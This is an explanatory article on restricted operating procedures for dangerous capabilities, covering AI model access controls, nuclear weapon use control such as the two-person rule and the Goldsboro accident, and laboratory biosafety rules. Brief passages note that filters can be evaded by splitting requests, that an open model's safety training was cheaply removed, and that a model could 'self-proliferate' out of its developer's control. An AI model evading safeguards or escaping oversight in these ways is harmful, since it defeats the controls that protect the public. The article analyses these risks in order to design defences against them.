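# Restricted Operating Procedures for Dangerous Capabilities

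## What is a restricted operating procedure, and when is it used instead of a ban?

A restricted operating procedure is a set of rules and technical limits on who may use a capability, under whose supervision, and for which steps. Armed forces apply such procedures to nuclear weapons, laboratories to dangerous pathogens, health authorities to certain medicines and, more recently, AI companies to their most advanced models. In each case, the institution wants to keep using something that could do great damage through malice or carelessness, so it restricts how people can use it instead of banning it.

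Safe-deposit boxes are an everyday example of a restricted operating procedure. The bank stores valuables but limits access to them. A clerk checks the customer's identity and goes with them to the vault, where their key fits only one of hundreds of boxes. Opening that box also requires the bank's key.

### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

A dangerous capability is the power of a tool, organism or AI model to cause severe harm if someone misuses or mishandles it. Applying that definition also requires a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, by what route and with what other resources. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing language models, requires one before any capability is called dangerous, because the same capability can be dangerous under one threat model but not another. For example, a language model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little for a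 trained microbiologist but perhaps a good deal for a novice.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to define when an AI model is dangerous. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them breaking into computer systems, helping to build weapons, manipulating people, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's systems and pays for its own computing. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, meaning something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Under this rule, a developer cannot call a model safe on the grounds that misuse seems unlikely, because the likelihood of misuse depends partly on the procedures around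 the model, and the rule is meant to help decide how strong those procedures must be.

Many dangerous capabilities are also dual use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often through the same steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of training data about pathogens. A model trained on such data can assist with vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Finding software flaws is also dual use, because it is a necessary step in both repairing and exploiting them. A regulator can't ban the harmful part of a dual-use capability without also banning the beneficial part.

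### Three ways to restrict use

Institutions restrict dangerous capabilities in three main ways. Staged access gives a capability to a few vetted users first and to more users later, if at all. Supervised operation requires another person or system to watch or approve the use. Restricted steps and outputs limit what anyone, including authorized users, can do with the capability.

| Strategy | Nuclear weapons | Laboratory | AI model |
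|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Only staff who have passed screening may work with weapons | A supplier of synthetic DNA checks who a customer is before selling | A developer opens a new model to a small group first and widens access later |
| Supervised operation | Two authorised people must both take part in certain acts (the two-person rule) | An experienced worker watches a newcomer until the newcomer is proficient | A person must approve code before the model runs it |
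| Restricted steps and outputs | A coded lock prevents arming without the right code | The supplier declines to make dangerous genetic sequences | A filter blocks answers that contain malicious code |

Both DNA checks appear among the defences against biological attack that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe.

Most real procedures combine the strategies, because they fail in different ways. Vetting doesn't stop a trusted user who becomes malicious, or a thief who has obtained a trusted user's password. Supervision depends on the supervisor's attention and understanding. Limits on outputs can fail when a user assembles a harmful result from harmless-looking parts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can evade some automated filters this way, by splitting a malicious request into innocent steps or spreading it over several accounts.

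### Banning, releasing or removing the capability

A restricted operating procedure is expensive to run, and it makes sense only when the capability is worth keeping, its useful and harmful applications are hard to separate, and someone controls access well enough to refuse new users and cut off existing ones. A ban is cheaper and easier to enforce if the benefit is small, and open release does more good if the possible harm is small.

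The case against a ban is strongest where defenders need the same tool as attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that this is true of cybersecurity. Attackers may get similar abilities by using freely available models slightly behind the best ones, stealing a model, or building their own. Denying the tool to everyone would then leave defenders without it while some attackers had it. The paper proposes a scale from promoting access, for low-risk capabilities, through managing access to denying it by default. Even "deny by default" is not a ban, since a select few defenders still get access, and developers might let vetted researchers work under supervision or give a wider group a weaker derived tool. It is less clear how far this argument applies outside cybersecurity. A hospital does not need a recipe for nerve gas to treat people exposed to it, so banning that kind of capability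 would deprive defenders of much less.

Open release is the opposite approach. For AI models, it usually means publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and modify. Open release lets researchers with little money study the model, speakers of neglected languages adapt it, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. These benefits are considerable, but publication is irreversible. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find another copy.

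Safeguards inside an open-weight model do not last well either. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that regulators can learn little about altered versions from a safety test of the original model. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and slow usage, revoke access, and repair or retire the model, but it can do none of these things to copies once it has published the weights.

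The remaining alternative is to remove the capability. Developers can filter dangerous material from the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But it may also damage useful abilities, because dual-use material that helps an attacker can also help a vaccine researcher. Unlearning looks weaker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a small amount of targeted retraining may restore what a model has unlearned, and a user can also supply missing knowledge in the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists reliable unlearning as an open research problem. For now, removal can supplement a restricted operating procedure but seldom replaces one.

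### The two errors

Any procedure that allows some uses and refuses others will sometimes block a legitimate user or request, which is called a false positive, and sometimes let a harmful one through, which is called a false negative. Unless the people or machines doing the sorting get better at it, a stricter rule produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 9,999 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate. The filter is quite accurate by ordinary standards, but harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on legitimate requests produces far more wrongful blocks than correct ones.

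Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is harmful, *H* the harm from letting a harmful request through, and *L* the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Blocking has the lower expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *H*). If missing an attack does a million times as much harm as refusing a legitimate customer, the institution should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Procedures for catastrophic risks can therefore look absurdly strict to users and still be rational. The weakest part of this calculation is *H*, because nobody has good figures for disasters that have not happened, and people who disagree about how strict a procedure should be are often disagreeing about its value.

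An institution can partly avoid the trade-off by learning more about the user or the request. A question about a virus is less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, which is why some schemes give verified users of AI models more access than the public gets.

The same two mistakes can occur in policy as well as in single decisions. Toh and Jain warn against releasing every gain in AI capability with unrestricted access, and equally against locking down weak systems out of fear of the strongest ones.

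### Least privilege and separation of privilege

Much of the theory behind these procedures comes from computer security. By 1975, many organisations had begun to share one large computer among users who were not all allowed to see the same files. That year, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for such machines, two of which apply far outside computing.

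The principle of least privilege says that every user and program should have only the permissions that the job requires. For example, an airline reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent also needs to print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might prevent reservation agents from printing lists so that a police request for one goes to a manager of suitable rank. This restriction is useful even if the reservation agents are honest, because it limits damage from accidents and errors as much as from malice. It also shortens investigations, since fewer people could have misused the permission. The military rule of "need-to-know" is the same idea.

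Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one and giving them to different holders. Saltzer and Schroeder cite the safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. Because no one holder has both keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

The protection depends on the two key holders being independent. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling for a trick, and the tricks are unrelated, both will be fooled one time in ten thousand. If the same story fools both, the second key adds nothing. Separation of privilege reduces false negatives, but it also increases false positives, because a legitimate user now has two keys that can go missing.

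Another of the eight principles, "fail-safe defaults", is that rules should deny access by default and state who may enter, instead of allowing access by default and listing who may not. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a system of permissions tends to keep out someone who should have been admitted, and that person complains, whereas an error in a system of exclusions tends to let in someone who should have been refused, and possibly nobody notices. An institution that judges its procedure by the complaints it receives will therefore hear a great deal about wrongful refusals and very little about wrongful admissions.

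All three strategies already had counterparts in the computing of the time. Files carried lists of authorised users. A "prescript" was a rule that a user had to follow before gaining access, intended to let a person judge whether the access was needed. A program could also show a user the average of a set of figures without showing the figures themselves, which is a restricted output in the modern sense. Designers could rarely control information after its release, and the few systems built to do so were incomplete. Publishers of open-weight models face much the same difficulty.

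### Restrictions on AI models already in use

An AI developer may discover a danger only after thousands of customers depend on the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a list of what it can then do short of switching the model off. They built on an earlier table of deployment controls by Shevlane and colleagues, and sorted the options into four kinds of restriction:

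- **By user.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- **By frequency.** It caps the number of requests in a given period, the calls the model makes to other software, the number of users, or the number of applications that run on the model.
- **By feature.** It filters outputs, shortens the amount of text the model can take into account at once, stops customers from retraining the model, or limits how far it can act on its own.
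- **By use case.** It forbids high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions built for one task, or cuts the model's connection to tools such as a web browser.

Shutdown is a fifth category, and it ranges from withdrawing a model from sale to destroying it.

Restrictions by user are a form of staged access, and restrictions by feature and use case mostly fall under restricted steps and outputs. Frequency limits don't fit either category very well. They reduce how often anyone can perform a harmful act without preventing it, which helps against mass-produced disinformation but hardly at all against a weapon design that someone needs to obtain only once. Supervision is largely missing from the list because O'Brien and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate stage, in which a developer learns when to apply a restriction. They also list "removal of dangerous capabilities" under features,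 though they concede that one common technique for it, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

One of their imagined cases combines two restrictions. A company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, and users respond by building agents, programs in which the model carries out long tasks by itself. Journalists then find that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company brings back the hourly cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls. The cap contains the harm, and the list of approved customers reduces false positives.

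The company in this story can act because customers reach the model through its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their scheme because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there.

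## How are nuclear weapons kept ready for use but hard to misuse?

A government entrusts its nuclear weapons to crews in bombers, submarines and underground bunkers, who may have to fire within minutes of an order. Unlike an AI company that hosts its own model, it has no central switch, so it has to build the restrictions into the weapon, the crew's routine and the message that carries the order.

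### The always/never requirement

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never dilemma". His colleague Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, wrote that political leaders had asked US commanders to do the impossible. For deterrence, commanders had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any time and in all conceivable circumstances.

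Many measures that make nuclear weapons safer also make them less ready for use, and vice versa. A lock that stops a thief also stops a crew that has not received the code. A bomber that circles with live weapons can retaliate after a surprise attack on its base, but it can also crash. An accidental or unauthorized detonation could destroy a city. On the theory of deterrence, unreliable weapons are dangerous too, because an enemy who expects them to fail may be more willing to attack.

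The first American bombs favoured safety over readiness. Crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives that would set it off, and inserted it only when they meant to arm the bomb. In the late 1950s the United States began to replace these bombs with "sealed-pit" weapons, which held everything in one casing and were ready for immediate use. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) record differing views of the new weapons' safety. In August 1958 a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Six months later a study at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, described safety as "playing percentages", because a perfectly safe weapon would not be a useful one. The study put the risk of a spontaneous explosion at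 one in a hundred million, excluding human error.

Much of the later work on use control, the term for measures that reserve a weapon for authorised use, concerns people. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) traces coded locks to the fear that weapons would be used by accident, by terrorists, by allies, or by battlefield commanders acting on their own. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* sorts the people on the American side by their powers. The president has the legal authority to order an attack. Some senior officers have at times had permission to use weapons without asking the president, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president. Junior officers have no such authority but physically control the weapons. Most of the safeguards below apply to junior officers.

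### Screening and the two-person rule

People must pass screening before they may work near a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the Personnel Reliability Program examines each candidate's background, health and use of alcohol and drugs. Supervisors keep monitoring those admitted and can withdraw their certification. In July 2008, three members of a missile crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while they held devices containing launch codes. The Air Force decertified all three from missile work and disciplined six more officers, including two squadron commanders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

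Screening removes people who show warning signs. It is much less effective with people who hide an illness or a grievance, and it may encourage hiding, since an officer who asks for help risks losing the job. It also doesn't stop a reliable person from making a mistake. The 1959 Sandia study therefore called for weapons that could withstand "gross human misconduct, sabotage, and impulsive or psychotic actions", however carefully the Air Force chose its crews.

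The two-person rule guards against some risks that screening misses. It requires two qualified people to be present, each able to see what the other is doing, whenever anyone comes near a nuclear weapon or its controls. By 1959 the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its missiles, was citing a "Two-Man Policy" as one reason not to worry about accidents. The rule can stop a lone saboteur, and the second person may catch the first person's honest mistake. It fails if the two conspire, if the same false message deceives both, or if one is not paying attention.

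The last of these was apparently routine. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of nuclear procedures, wrote that crews had long slept on duty in "blatant violation" of the rule while the Air Force ignored it. When one officer is asleep, only the other is keeping watch, although the post still satisfies the rule on paper.

### What a second person adds

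As with any pair of keys, the protection depends on the two holders failing independently. If, for illustration, each officer would act wrongly once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both will act wrongly in the same case once in a million. Even a small overlap between their failures would make this much more likely.

Now suppose that 5% of each officer's failures have a cause that affects both officers, such as a forged order or a fault in their training. Both then fail from a shared cause with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or once in 20,000 cases. Their unrelated failures still coincide about once in a million cases, which hardly changes the total. The overlap therefore makes a joint failure about fifty times more likely than if all their failures were unrelated.

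Adding a third officer who must also agree would barely help. Three unrelated failures would coincide once in a billion cases, but a cause that affects all three officers would still occur once in 20,000. Making each officer ten times more reliable would reduce shared failures only tenfold, assuming the 5% overlap stayed the same. Reducing the overlap would be better, for example by having the second officer check the order through a separate channel.

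The rule also makes the "always" requirement harder to meet. If each officer is absent 1% of the time, both are present 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98% of the time, so a post that needs two people is unavailable about 2% of the time. Appointing three officers and letting any two of them act reduces this to about 0.03%, because the post is then unavailable only if at least two are absent. However, three possible pairs of officers could then collude, instead of one.

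| Rule | Wrongful act, unrelated failures | Wrongful act, 5% shared cause | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Two of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 | About 2% |
| Two of three | About 1 in 333,000 | About 1 in 19,000 | About 0.03% |

The two-of-three rule looks worthwhile here. It triples the risk from unrelated failures, but that hardly matters when a shared cause accounts for most of the risk, and the post is available far more often. This assumes that the shared cause affects all three officers together and that their absences are unrelated. The second assumption could easily be wrong in a war, because a bomb that kills one officer in a bunker will probably kill the others. The lapses of the three Minot officers who fell asleep were also related.

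### Permissive action links

Requiring a second person does little to prevent misuse if someone steals the weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which were ready for use by allied forces. The lock is part of the weapon's arming or firing system and keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The earliest were little more than locks wired into the controls, according to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*. Later versions encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, so bypassing the lock is not enough. Some also wreck the weapon, without a nuclear explosion, if they detect tampering.

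These locks help against a thief, an ally who seizes a weapon, or a crew that wants to act without orders, but not against someone who has the code. Because the locks control only arming, they cannot by themselves prevent a fire or crash from scattering plutonium.

Controls on nuclear weapons also protect best before a war begins. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, American controls concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any nuclear strike. After a first limited strike, it argues, commanders need more flexibility and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows, just when leaders most want to signal restraint. It recommends that the United States rely less on limited nuclear strikes. American policy appears to be moving the other way. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United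 States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options", according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A coded lock prevents misuse only if the code is secret. Blair claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles for launch was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. This control was in the launch centre, separate from the warhead, but its purpose was similar to that of a warhead lock. Without the code, the crew's keys were not supposed to launch the missile.

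When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That setting alone proves little, since a combination lock can be left at zeros and still need other digits to open. But Blair added that the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code; the crew only checked the zeros and turned a switch. The 1978 checklist, by contrast, included a step for inserting an unlock code.

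His best evidence is the SAC history for 1977, which explains the change. SAC wanted fewer crews to save money, so it planned to let one officer sleep during a shift. To make that safe, it had to remove the enable code from the launch centre, ending the centre's "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

If Blair quoted these documents fairly, the Air Force's denial is hard to believe as a description of what crews did. The digits matter less than where the code was kept. The SAC history implies that crews had the code in the room before 1977, so a secret number would have stopped them no better than a row of zeros. Launching still required two people, at least on paper. The coded lock therefore added very little to the two-person rule until SAC decided to relax that rule.

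### Authenticating an order

The 1977 change tied the lock to a fourth safeguard, authentication, in which a crew checks that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply codes to both the president and the missile crews, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. A crew that receives an order checks its codes, then uses the enclosed unlock code to enable the missile, a step that an officer in the article compares to cocking a pistol. The crew then casts what the Air Force calls a "launch vote".

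Authentication can stop a crew from acting on an impostor's order or a garbled message, but the crew cannot use it to judge whether an order is sensible or whether the warning that prompted it was false. A genuine order will pass even if the president who gave it is mistaken, drunk or deranged.

Another officer in the same article says that the Minuteman system has "no single points of failure". That may be true of the equipment, but one person can decide to use it. A US president can consult advisers before ordering a nuclear attack but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but this is a much weaker check than requiring a second person to turn a key, because they would have to judge the order unlawful within minutes and then disobey it.

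The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) found that authority to order nuclear use seems to rest with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed country, not just the United States. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019), a survey of these arrangements, opens with a remark Richard Nixon made to congressmen in November 1973, during the Watergate scandal. Nixon said he could go into his office and pick up the telephone, and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

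The case for leaving one person in charge rests on the "always" requirement. Incoming missiles may leave only minutes to respond, and an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off whoever had to consent. But this is a poor argument for letting one person start a nuclear war without having been attacked, because there would usually be time to consult. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted both to restrain a president who sought to strike first without apparent cause and to protect presidents from pressure to retaliate in haste. Requiring a second person's approval would not remove the danger of hasty retaliation if both people saw the same false alarm.

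The law professor Roger Fisher once proposed a grimmer check, surgically implanting the codes in a volunteer whom the president would have to kill to get them. Fisher wanted the president to hesitate, but according to Xataka On's *For Years, the Password to the U.S. Nuclear Button Was Embarrassingly Simple*, the Pentagon objected that this might distort the president's judgement and prevent action in a crisis.

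### The Goldsboro accident

Screening, second officers, codes and authentication mainly control what people do, but a nuclear weapon could also go off by accident. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Either could have produced an explosion about 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

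The crew had left both bombs in the "safe" setting. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a declassified Sandia review from 1987 that sets out what happened to one of them:

1. A pin was supposed to keep the bomb's generator unarmed until a crew member pulled a cord in the cockpit. The aircraft twisted as it broke apart, and this pulled the pin out.
2. As the bomb fell, a cable came free, and the generator switched on the bomb's internal power.
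3. Switches that respond to air pressure operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries activated.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

It did not explode, because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. But a Sandia report written the month after the crash found that the impact had turned its safety switch to "armed". The same kind of switch had prevented the first bomb from detonating. Its failure in the second happened to be harmless because the impact also broke the switch's contacts, which the bomb needed in order to detonate.

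People who have studied the accident disagree about how to describe it. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that an explosion had been averted by "the slightest margin of chance". But the last safeguard did hold, and an engineer in an internal Sandia film said that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. How reassuring that is depends on how reliable the switch was, and the film also mentions some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated inadvertently. One can't turn that number into a probability without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but it is strong evidence against the assurance that Eisenhower had received.

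The accident also shows how a single cause can make several mechanical safeguards fail together. Jones counted four safety devices on the bomb, three of which failed. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have given a tiny risk of losing all three. But several of the steps relied on a fall from the aircraft as evidence that the crew had released the bomb on purpose, and a bomb also falls when the aircraft breaks up. The final switch held because it depended instead on a deliberate setting in the cockpit.

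In this case, at least, removing the cords served both the "always" and the "never" requirements. SAC's commander had proposed removing them in 1959 because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. A programme to do so was already under way when the B-52 crashed, and the Sandia analysts urged the Air Force to speed it up.

Improvement was otherwise slow. In the late 1960s officials adopted a standard that the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, across an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons, should be no more than one in a million. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not predict how its weapons would behave in some accidents, or even calculate how unsafe they were. It said four types of weapon needed urgent attention, and all four were still a concern years after the Pentagon accepted its recommendations in 1979. After another B-52 carrying nuclear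 weapons crashed in Greenland in 1968, the Pentagon took the more drastic step of reducing readiness by no longer keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) recounts.

### Human control since 2024

AI raises the question of whether people will remain involved in the decision to use nuclear weapons at all. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

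The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the warnings and advice that would inform it. US policy goes further. In a May 2026 report, the Trump administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The same survey lists commitments to human control, in varying words, from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. But there are no agreed definitions or limits, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

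AI can weaken human control over a nuclear launch even if it only informs the decision. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement and choose from a list of options that an algorithm has drawn up. If one AI system supplies both the warning and the options, the human who approves a launch is hardly an independent check on it. Overlap between two officers weakens their checks on each other in the same way. Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants a formal commitment from the nuclear powers, and talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

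Governments have so far preferred to declare support for human control of nuclear weapons rather than accept obligations to maintain it. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Most of these states had endorsed some version of the principle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead towards centralised global control of the technology.

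The United States and China have kept talking. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

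By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen agreement is broader than the one in Lima because it covers all military decisions. It may also be weaker, because "involved" can mean less than "control". The Pentagon, for example, distinguishes a weapon that needs a person to select and authorise its targets from one that a person only supervises and can stop, but a human is involved in both. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

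## How do laboratories handle pathogens that could start an epidemic?

Pathogens are harder to count and lock away than nuclear weapons because they are invisible and multiply, and a laboratory worker can carry one home without knowing. Laboratories therefore put much of their effort into containment, which means keeping the organism inside the equipment and the room. Laboratory workers, unlike missile crews, rarely have to act within minutes, so they can tolerate slow and awkward routines. In the United States, separate rules cover how to contain a pathogen, who may possess it, and which experiments the government will fund.

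### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level is a combination of working practices, equipment and building features. According to *Biosafety Level Requirements*, guidance from ASPR, the US agency for health emergencies, the lead researcher and the institution's biosafety staff and committees choose a level for each project. They consider how the organism spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and what the work involves. Two projects on the same organism may therefore need different levels.

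Each level adds to the precautions of the one below:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisms** | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Moderate danger if inhaled, swallowed or touched | May spread through the air and kill | High risk of deadly airborne infection, with no vaccine or treatment |
| **Staff** | Training in the procedures, under a scientist's supervision | Training in handling pathogens | Medical monitoring, and vaccination where available | Extensive special training |
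| **Equipment** | Coat, gloves and eye protection at an open bench | Safety cabinet for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets | Safety cabinet for all work with the organism, and sometimes respirators | Sealed cabinet, or full-body suit with its own air supply |
| **Air** | No special handling | No special handling | Flows inward from clean areas and is not recirculated | Dedicated supply and exhaust |
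| **Entry and exit** | Ordinary door and a sink | Self-closing door, with access restricted during work | Two interlocked doors, with access controlled at all times | Isolated zone; staff change clothes to enter and shower to leave |

The building changes most at biosafety level 3, where the room becomes a second barrier around the safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects the worker from the pathogens inside. If a pathogen escapes the cabinet, air flowing in from the corridor should keep it inside the room. The two barriers are not fully independent, since a power cut could stop the fans in both. Level 4 adds precautions for diseases that doctors could not treat if containment failed.

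The American manual that defines the biosafety levels is advisory. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* stresses in its foreword that it was not written as a regulation, though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. The law is much stricter about who may possess the most dangerous organisms.

### The select agent rules

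In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress responded the next year with a law on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could most severely threaten people, animals or crops. CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce it together. The regulations, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, part of the government's online legal code, work roughly as follows:

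1. **Registration.** An institution must register before it acquires a select agent, and it needs approval for later changes. It also appoints a Responsible Official to answer for compliance. If that person leaves, the institution may keep its agents only if it appoints a replacement whom the government has vetted.
2. **Background checks.** Nobody may handle a select agent without government approval, which follows a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Staff who work with the most dangerous group, known as Tier 1, also undergo checks on their suitability, much like people who work near nuclear weapons.
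3. **Inventories.** The institution keeps a current list of what it has in long-term storage and records who has had access. It needs approval before it sends an agent to another laboratory.
4. **Inspections.** Government inspectors visit, sometimes without warning, to compare the laboratory with its paperwork.
5. **Incident reports.** The institution must report any theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one. The agencies send Congress a yearly summary, such as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021).

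The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 it covered 230 institutions and carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active risk assessments and denied access to 18 people. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

As with nuclear crews, background checks can miss a threat from a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an experienced anthrax researcher with authorised access at an Army laboratory. Vetting schemes are meant to admit specialists like him. However, Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

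Inventories work less well for microbes than for warheads, because someone can take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the vial count. Inventories also omit vials that everyone has forgotten. In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found six vials of smallpox virus that were decades old. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, to keep the virus.

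### Accidents in Beijing and Atlanta

In spring 2004, less than a year after the SARS epidemic ended, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught the disease. One of them, a graduate student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed it on to others. Nine people fell ill in all, and the authorities isolated hundreds of contacts. Neither researcher was known to have worked with live SARS virus. Chinese investigators concluded that staff had taken virus from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one, believing they had killed it.

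CDC made a similar mistake in Atlanta in June 2014, although it was one of the two agencies that oversaw other laboratories' work with select agents. Staff in a high-containment laboratory treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, saw no growth in a test, and passed the samples to laboratories with fewer precautions. About a week later, a worker noticed bacteria growing on a plate left over from the test. CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees, none of whom fell ill. Its inquiry found that the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff.

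In both cases, the containment equipment may have worked perfectly. Once staff believed that a sample was dead, they had no reason to use the cabinet, the airflow or the interlocked doors, so one mistake was enough to bypass every barrier. An independent second test might have revealed the mistake, which stronger walls could not have done.

### What the incident figures can show

American institutions reported 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts of select agents in 2024. Eight of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors, and the institution recovered the material in the ninth. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, none of the releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory.

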